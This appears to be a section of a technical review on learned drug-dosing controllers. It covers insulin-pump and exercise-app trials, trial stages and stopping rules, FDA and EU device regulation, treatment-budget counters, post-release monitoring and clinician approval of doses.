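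Kobayati and colleagues also reported that the program made 504 recommendations, one per person per week, and that participants overrode 41 of them (8 percent). Any cumulative change of more than 30 percent needed approval from the clinical team, which approved all 50 such changes without modification.

Three earlier randomised trials of similar advice systems, with 37 to 80 participants each, found no improvement in glucose control. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that their own trial may have succeeded partly because it enrolled only people with high HbA1c, who had more room to improve.

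UVA Health's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports a 16-week trial in 30 people with type 2 diabetes. Time in range rose from 54.1 to 75.3 percent for those who received weekly dose advice from an algorithm, and from 50.2 to 55.3 percent for those who adjusted their own doses. The algorithm used a continuous glucose monitor while the other group relied on self-monitoring, so the monitor may explain part of the difference. UVA Health doesn't describe the algorithm as reinforcement learning. Novo Nordisk, an insulin manufacturer, funded the trial.

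### The standard set by insulin pumps

Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes the main trial of the twiist automated insulin pump in type 2 diabetes, which followed 307 adults aged 19 to 85 for 13 weeks without a comparison group. HbA1c fell from 8.1 to 7.4 percent, and time in the target glucose range rose from 57 to 73 percent. Results were similar in people over 65 and in those who needed more than 100 units of insulin a day.

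The twiist trial covered nearly 28,000 days of treatment, compared with 80 in the Shanghai trial. Its participants were also treated during their everyday lives, without a doctor confirming each dose.

The success of these pumps is not evidence for reinforcement learning, because Control-IQ, the MiniMed 780G and the other automated pumps described earlier use other control methods. Bellini doesn't describe twiist's controller as reinforcement learning either. A learned controller would need to match these pumps, which already work well, not just improve on having no automation.

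### HeartSteps: learning when to stay silent

HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short walks to inactive people. Its algorithm can explore with real users because a poor suggestion does them very little harm. But *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that frequent suggestions become a burden, and that people get used to them or stop engaging with the app. The algorithm therefore has to learn when a suggestion is worth the added burden.

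*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm designed for a 90-day trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, the algorithm either sends a suggestion or sends nothing. If the phone's sensors indicate that the person may be driving, it is restricted to sending nothing, which is a form of action masking.

The algorithm tracks the burden of earlier messages with a number $X$:

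$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + e_{t+1}$$

Here $e_{t+1}$ is 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision and 0 otherwise. This is the same rule as for residual insulin, with messages in place of doses. A message's contribution halves about every 13.5 decisions, or 2.7 days. If the app sent a suggestion at every decision, $X$ would climb toward 20. The count also includes messages the app sends when someone has been sitting too long.

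The algorithm then compares the expected benefit of a suggestion with its later cost. It sends the suggestion with probability

$$\Pr\{\text{benefit now} > \eta(X)\}$$

where $\eta(X)$ is the estimated loss of future activity from sending another message at the current level of burden. Suppose the estimated benefit is 0.10 on the algorithm's scale, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If $\eta$ is 0.04 because the person has had few recent messages, the probability of sending is 88 percent. If many recent messages have raised $\eta$ to 0.12, the probability falls to 34 percent.

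Liao and colleagues keep this probability away from 0 and 1, so the data include similar situations with and without a suggestion. The exact probability of each decision is also known, so researchers who later use importance weighting don't have to estimate it, as they do with hospital records.

The idea that burden builds up came from an earlier study of 37 adults, in which the app sent suggestions at random 30 percent of the time for 42 days. Suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study, and seemed to have less effect after many recent messages. *Did we personalize?* (2023) describes the later trial, in which 91 users received suggestions at fixed probabilities for a week before the learning algorithm took over. The paper uses resampling to check whether the algorithm had adapted to individuals or only appeared to.

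HeartSteps shows that a program can run in people's daily lives while accounting for the burden of its own actions. But $\eta(X)$ works like a penalty on each message, and the algorithm has no hard limit on the total number it sends. Its reward, the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, is also available much sooner than the benefit of an eye injection or a chemotherapy cycle.

### PEARL: the importance of the comparison group

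*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, November 2026) reports on PEARL, the largest of these trials, which enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users and analysed data from 7,711 of them. One group received no prompts. The other three received one prompt a day, chosen at random in one group, by fixed rules based on a questionnaire in another, and by a learning algorithm in the third. The algorithm chose among six themes and two times of day. Participants could dismiss a prompt or turn notifications off.

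| Learned prompts compared with | Extra steps a day, month 1 | Extra steps a day, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 296 | 210 |
| Random prompts | 218 | Not significant |
| Fixed rules | 238 | Not significant |

The second month was the main test. Results from the other groups show that much of the lasting benefit may have come from getting any prompt at all. If the trial had compared reinforcement learning only with no prompts, it would have looked clearly successful. A dosing controller could look successful for the same reason if it were tested only against untreated or poorly treated patients.

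Some prompts in the learning group were random because the algorithm kept exploring, and this may have hidden part of its advantage. The paper's description could mean that either 20–30 percent or 70–80 percent of the prompts were random. Most participants were women (86 percent), and all were Fitbit users who had chosen to take part.

PEARL didn't test whether the algorithm could save treatments, because the algorithm had to send one prompt every day. This makes the comparison between the three prompted groups fair, since no group could do better simply by receiving more prompts. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar design in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, who received daily messages chosen either by reinforcement learning or at random.

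### Stages of a sound trial

A dosing controller should take on responsibility gradually, in four stages.

During silent running, the controller receives live patient data and records its recommendations without showing them to clinicians. This can reveal missing test results, late readings and recommended doses outside the agreed limits, but not how patients would respond to the controller's treatment.

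With a treatment budget, the controller must count the treatments the patient actually receives. Suppose an eye patient may have eight injections a year, and the doctor gives one in March that the controller would have skipped. The controller has to deduct that injection from the budget before making its next recommendation. Silent running can therefore test single decisions, but not how well the controller would spread eight injections over a year.

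In the advice-with-approval stage, which the Shanghai trial reached, a clinician sees each recommendation and decides whether to follow it. Researchers should record the reason for every refusal and check whether refusals are concentrated among the sickest patients, because a low overall refusal rate could hide poor advice for a small group.

Under supervised control, the controller treats the patient while a clinician watches and can take over. The limits should be tighter than in normal use, and the first patients should start one at a time. The gap between them must be long enough for the drug's full effect to appear. With a slow drug such as weekly insulin, starting a new patient every day would expose many people before the first problem became visible.

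In a randomised comparison, some patients receive the controller's treatment and others receive a simple protocol with the same budget and safety limits. The researchers need to set rules for stopping the trial early before it starts.

Suppose 2 percent of patients would have a severe low under ordinary care during the trial. The researchers plan to check the first 20 patients treated by the controller:

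| Stop the trial if | Chance of stopping if the true rate is 2% | Chance of stopping if the true rate is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more of 20 have a severe low | 0.7% | 60% |
| 2 or more of 20 have a severe low | 6% | 82% |

The stricter rule catches a dangerous controller more often but is also more likely to stop an acceptable one. It is probably the better choice at this early stage, because researchers can restart a trial after investigating but can't undo an injury.

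The trial also needs a stopping rule for undertreatment. A rule that counted only episodes of severely low blood sugar would not have stopped the controllers that gave almost no insulin in the MINT experiment.

### What zero severe events can rule out

If each patient has a probability $p$ of severe harm, the chance of seeing none in $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with zero events makes this chance 5 percent:

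$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of the 300 patients in a trial has a severe event, the probability $p$ that a patient has one during the trial could still be about 1 percent. If 10,000 people used the controller for the same length of time, about 100 of them could be seriously harmed.

The length of treatment matters as well. Five days without an event are much less reassuring than a year without one. If events occur at a constant rate, the same reasoning gives the most frequent rate that a trial can't exclude:

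| Trial | People using the system | Days of treatment in total | Highest share of people harmed | Most frequent rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai hospital trial | 16 | 80 | 17% | One event every 27 days |
| McGill weekly advice | 42 | 3,528 | 6.9% | One event every 3.2 years |
| A trial as large as twiist's, if no one were harmed | 307 | 27,937 | 1.0% | One event every 26 years |

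These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. But the Shanghai result doesn't rule out a controller that causes a severe low in each patient about once a month.

A trial large enough to show a benefit can still be far too small to detect a doubling of serious harm. The McGill trial needed only 84 patients in total to detect a half-point difference in HbA1c. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in severe harm from 1 to 2 percent, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group.

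Milder events, such as time below 54 mg/dL, are more common than severe ones, so they can give researchers earlier warning. This helps only if both have the same causes. A controller that rarely lets glucose drift low could still cause a severe low by giving insulin for a meal the patient skipped.

### Refusals, spent budgets and rescue doses

Patient outcomes alone don't show how well a controller performed, because clinicians and backup rules can stop its mistakes before they cause harm. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which would cause severe low blood sugar. If the trial's doctors catch 18, only two severe lows happen. On a busier ward where doctors catch half, there would be 10. A trial report should include every refused dose, who refused it (the doctor, the patient or an automatic shield) and what the patient received instead.

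The same information is needed for the control group. In the McGill trial, participants and their doctors changed insulin settings 65 times without the weekly advice. Those changes are part of ordinary care, and the control group might have done worse without them.

A trial of a controller with a treatment budget should report how many patients used up their allowance, when they did so and how they fared afterwards. Suppose 100 eye patients are each allowed eight injections for the year, and 20 run out after nine months. A trial that ended at nine months would miss any loss of vision in the last three. Even a full-year average could hide it. If those 20 patients lost 10 letters each on the eye chart and the other 80 gained 5 each, the group would still show an average gain of 2 letters.

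A dosing budget can look more successful than it was if rescue doses are left out of the count. If the controller's patients have six planned injections a year and the comparison group has eight, the controller appears to save two injections. But if its patients also need an average of 2.5 rescue injections, they have more injections in total, and some of them had to get worse before receiving a rescue injection. The main count should include every injection, and the trial should also report planned and rescue injections separately.

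## Approval and supervision in use

Before a company can sell a dosing controller, it needs trial results and evidence that the device stays safe when a sensor fails, a connection drops or the software changes. The rules for automated insulin pumps are the most developed, so they are a useful guide for controllers that dose other drugs.

### What the FDA requires

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) puts software that calculates insulin doses and commands a pump in class II, the middle one. Its maker must meet a set of requirements called special controls, which include:

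- clinical data from the intended users under realistic conditions, and either data or a clinical justification for each type of insulin
- a study showing that those users can operate the device safely
- tests showing that treatment stays safe when a connection fails and when it returns
- a stored record of commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections

The FDA can also require the maker to collect data after release to look for rare harms. The agency accepts tests on certain virtual patients in place of animal tests, but the special controls still require clinical data. MINT would not qualify because it has been tested only in simulation.

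The FDA (2025) cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm under this regulation in December 2025, and Medtronic received clearance for a controller in February 2026. Both used the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A learned policy might also qualify, but only if the learning raised no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A chemotherapy controller could not use this regulation. By law, a new type of device starts in class III, the strictest class, unless the FDA reclassifies it.

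FDA's non-binding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers controllers for other treatments, including anaesthesia, ventilation and blood-pressure drugs. It recommends that makers consider limiting the total drug delivered over time, including the part to which the body has not yet responded (the residual effect). Its other suggested limits are on the size of a dose and how fast it changes. A limit on the number of treatments isn't among the examples, so a maker would have to justify one from the drug's label or clinical evidence.

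If a trial adjusted an infusion once an hour and the controller adjusts it more often, the FDA guidance also calls for the maker to examine how the difference affects safety. The same should apply to a controller that treats less often than the protocol it is based on.

Under the guidance, makers who use machine learning should describe the model, the training process and how well the training patients represent the intended ones. They should also discuss their test plans with the agency early. The guidance includes no specific design recommendations for machine learning.

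Since February 2, 2026, the FDA's quality-system rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, although the agency considers its requirements substantially similar to the earlier ones. The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft from January 2025. The agency aims to finalise it in fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

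### The European Union

A dosing controller sold in the EU must satisfy the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 and, if it uses AI, the AI Act. The 2017 regulation puts closed-loop systems, which treat patients based on measurements the systems take themselves, in class III, its highest class. Software that only informs treatment decisions is in class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess devices in all these classes before they are sold.

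The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance and human oversight. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for the rest, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The Act as passed in 2024 put AI medical devices in the second group if they need assessment by a notified body. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

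These rules may change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device regulation in a way that would also change how the AI Act applies to medical devices. Makers should check both texts before relying on these classes and dates.

### Advice or automatic delivery

Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* describes a separate US device type for software that recommends changes to insulin therapy. It is also in class II, but its engineering is very different from that of an automatic controller. Advisory software has to give the clinician enough information to judge the recommendation, such as recent glucose, active insulin and the number of injections left. An automatic controller also has to do what the clinician would otherwise do, such as detecting that a sensor has failed or that a dose never arrived.

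In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposal to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Most dosing controllers aren't generative AI, but these two scales are useful for them too. A pump that can add only 0.1 units of insulin at a time may be less dangerous than an adviser that recommends a whole cycle of chemotherapy.

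Some designs fall between advisory and automatic. For example, a program might deliver a dose unless someone objects within ten minutes. If the nurse is too busy to check, the program doses automatically, so its maker should test it as an automatic controller.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

A frozen policy is the simpler case because the regulator has reviewed the version in use. It can still adapt to a patient. The heparin controller described earlier updated its estimate of how fast each patient cleared the drug, and a frozen policy could take such an estimate as an input. If the policy itself changes, earlier tests may no longer apply.

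US law lets a maker get approval for some changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), reissues a December 2024 text. A plan has three parts: the intended changes, the methods for testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

A plan for a dosing controller might allow retraining every three months on data from new patients. The maker could release a new version only if, in a fixed set of tests, it did not increase the time spent with blood glucose below 70 mg/dL and never exceeded the treatment limit. Raising the treatment limit itself, for example from eight eye injections a year to ten, would probably need a new review.

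The December 2024 text covers automatic updates as well as those a person approves. The FDA suggests that makers set clear limits on what automatic updates may change. They should also state how often updates will happen and whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. If a maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the agency can seize it.

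Frequent updates create more chances for error. If each update has a 2 percent chance of making the policy harmful in a way that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 8 percent with four updates and 65 percent with weekly updates. Learning from patients may also require exploration, which carries the risks described earlier.

### A counter outside the policy

The treatment counter should be a separate, simple program that retraining cannot alter. It should store a list of doses with their times, as any rolling limit requires. Each new dose would then go through four steps:

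1. Before sending the command, the counter records the dose with a unique number, its time and size, and the status "unknown".
2. The pump reports what it delivered under the same number. The counter changes the status to "given", or to "not given" if the pump confirms that it delivered nothing.
3. If no report arrives, the status stays "unknown".
4. If the controller sends the command again, it uses the same number, so that the pump can recognise a dose it has already delivered.

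Recording the dose first matters because the power could fail between delivery and recording. The controller may give another dose only if

$$N_{\text{given}} + N_{\text{unknown}} < n$$

where $n$ is the limit and both counts cover the current period. An unknown dose therefore counts as given. If it did not, a faulty connection could let the controller exceed the limit without leaving any sign of it.

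When the controller doesn't know whether an earlier dose is active, it should keep both possibilities in its estimate of the patient's state and check that the next dose is safe in either case. Assuming that the earlier dose is active could leave the patient undertreated, while assuming that it isn't could cause an overdose.

The list must also include doses the controller didn't order, such as an injection with a pen at home or by a nurse. The FDA recommends that before a device resumes automatic control, it ask the user about any treatment they gave. If the patient enters a dose the pump has already reported, someone has to match the two entries, or the dose will count twice.

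Clocks and replacement devices can also cause errors. The counter should measure elapsed time, so that crossing a time zone doesn't allow a dose early. A replacement pump should receive the list of past treatments before it starts treating. If the list is lost, a controller with a 24-hour limit could wait a day and start again. With a yearly limit on eye injections, the patient could lose their sight while waiting, so clinic staff would have to rebuild the list from medical records.

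### A pump restart that hides two doses

Suppose an insulin pump is allowed to give at most three correction doses in any 12 hours. It gives 1.5 units at 1 p.m. and receives a command for another 1.5 units at 2 p.m., but restarts before confirming the second dose. The restart erases its records of the first dose and the second command. At 3 p.m. the patient's glucose is 240 mg/dL, the target is 120 mg/dL, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL.

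With no active insulin, the patient would need 3 units. But if 70 percent of a dose's effect remains after each hour, the insulin still active from the two doses is

$$0.49 \times 1.5 + 0.7 \times 1.5 = 0.735 + 1.05 = 1.785 \text{ units}$$

If the pump never delivered the 2 p.m. dose, only 0.735 units remain. The table compares three ways of handling the gap.

| | Memory erased | 2 p.m. dose assumed given | 2 p.m. dose treated as uncertain |
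|---|---|---|---|
| Doses counted | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| New dose | 3.0 units | 1.2 units | 1.7 units |
| Glucose afterwards if the 2 p.m. dose was delivered | 49 mg/dL | 120 mg/dL | 101 mg/dL |
| Glucose afterwards if it was not | 91 mg/dL | 162 mg/dL | 143 mg/dL |

With the memory erased, the controller could cause dangerous hypoglycaemia. A shield that used the same empty record wouldn't help, because it would predict a glucose of 120 and approve the dose. The controller could also give three more doses before 1 a.m., making up to five in 12 hours.

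A separate counter would still hold both entries and allow only one more dose. Treating the 2 p.m. dose as uncertain leads to a dose between the two extremes, and glucose stays in range either way. If someone later confirms that the pump delivered nothing at 2 p.m., the counter can mark that dose "not given" and make it available again.

FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires connected pumps to record all drug delivery and to remain safe during and after interruptions. A pump that lost its dose history in a restart would probably not meet those requirements.

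### What to watch after release

Paulsen, an FDA digital health official, cites a 2024 article in which agency leaders argued for checking how well AI works where people use it. For a controller with a treatment budget, four measures are especially useful.

The first is how quickly patients use up their treatment budgets. Suppose 10 percent of trial patients had used all eight of their yearly eye injections by month nine, and six of a clinic's 30 patients have too. That is twice the expected number, but chance alone would produce six or more about 7 percent of the time. If 60 of 300 patients had run out, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Makers therefore need to pool results across clinics.

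The rate of blocked doses should be compared with the rate in testing, because a high rate can be normal, as it was for MINT. A sudden rise could mean that patients differ from those the policy was trained on. A sudden drop to zero may mean that the shield has stopped working.

Records of clinicians' overrides are more informative if they include the reason and whether the clinician gave more or less than the controller recommended. For example, if clinicians often reduce the dose for patients with kidney disease, that would suggest the controller misjudges how long the drug lasts in these patients.

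The patient population can also change while the controller stays the same. Suppose severe lows affect 1 percent of patients with healthy kidneys and 6 percent of those with kidney disease. If the share with kidney disease rises from 5 to 20 percent, the overall rate rises from 1.25 to 2 percent. Aldosari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, lists such shifts in data among the main barriers to using AI in health care. Reporting results by group would show whether the controller or the mix of patients had changed.

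### When to stop, and what happens next

Some warning signs call for stopping the controller in one patient, others for stopping it everywhere.

| Sign | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A patient received more treatments than the limit allows | The counter failed or missed a dose from another source | Stop for that patient; stop everywhere if the software is at fault |
| The counter and the pump's record disagree | A dose may be missing | Stop for that patient until someone resolves the difference |
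| Sensor readings stop | The patient's condition is unknown | Fall back after a set time |
| The dose stays at its maximum without the expected effect | The drug may not be reaching the patient, or the patient is getting worse | Call a clinician at once |
| Severe harm is more common than the trial suggested | The controller may be unsafe in ordinary use | Pause new patients and investigate |

A controller that works well can mask a patient's deterioration. If it keeps raising the vasopressor dose to hold blood pressure steady, the blood-pressure alarm will not sound. The FDA warns about this and recommends showing current and past doses, with alarms where necessary.

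The system's fallback depends on the treatment. According to a device summary reproduced by Innolitics, Omnipod 5 switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data and delivers no more than the preprogrammed background insulin. It returns to full automatic control when it gets a valid reading. For eye injections, the fallback could be an ordinary treat-and-extend schedule, with the doctor choosing the next date. In sepsis, the pump might hold the last safe infusion rate for a few minutes, but only if a nurse can arrive within that time.

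Whoever takes over from the controller needs to know how much drug the patient has received, why the controller stopped and how to fix the problem. If treatments are limited, they also need to know how many remain. When the limit exists only to save visits, the clinician must be free to exceed it, but the counter should record the extra treatment and continue from the true total. Before automatic control resumes, the estimate of residual effect must also include any drug given during the fallback.

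### Should a person approve every dose?

Approval can catch errors that no sensor would reveal. A nurse may know that a patient has just vomited lunch, or that a low blood-pressure reading came from a loose cuff. In the Shanghai trial, doctors rejected about one recommendation in ten. Approval also makes it clear who decided to give the dose.

People become worse at checking a system that is usually right. The FDA calls the tendency to trust automated information without verifying it *automation bias*, and warns that users may also monitor less carefully and lose skills they no longer practise. If one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, a doctor who reviews 20 a day will see one about every 50 working days. In the McGill trial, the clinical team approved all 50 of the large dose changes it reviewed. The advice may have been good every time, so this result doesn't show whether the team would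 have caught a bad recommendation.

Approving each decision is also impractical when decisions come every five minutes. At 30 seconds each, approving one patient's 288 daily decisions would take 2.4 hours. A ward with 20 patients would need two people approving doses around the clock, and a person at home would have to wake every five minutes overnight.

Having a doctor approve each treatment is much more practical when the treatment budget is tight. A doctor can review eight eye injections a year or one insulin dose a week, and the consequences of each are large enough to justify the time. For more frequent treatments, approval is best kept for unusual decisions, such as an especially large change or the last dose in the budget, while the controller makes routine decisions within fixed limits.

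Each approval should also expire. If a doctor approves 3 units at a glucose of 240 mg/dL but the pump is ready only 40 minutes later, when glucose has fallen to 150, the dose may no longer be safe. The controller should then recalculate the dose and request approval again.
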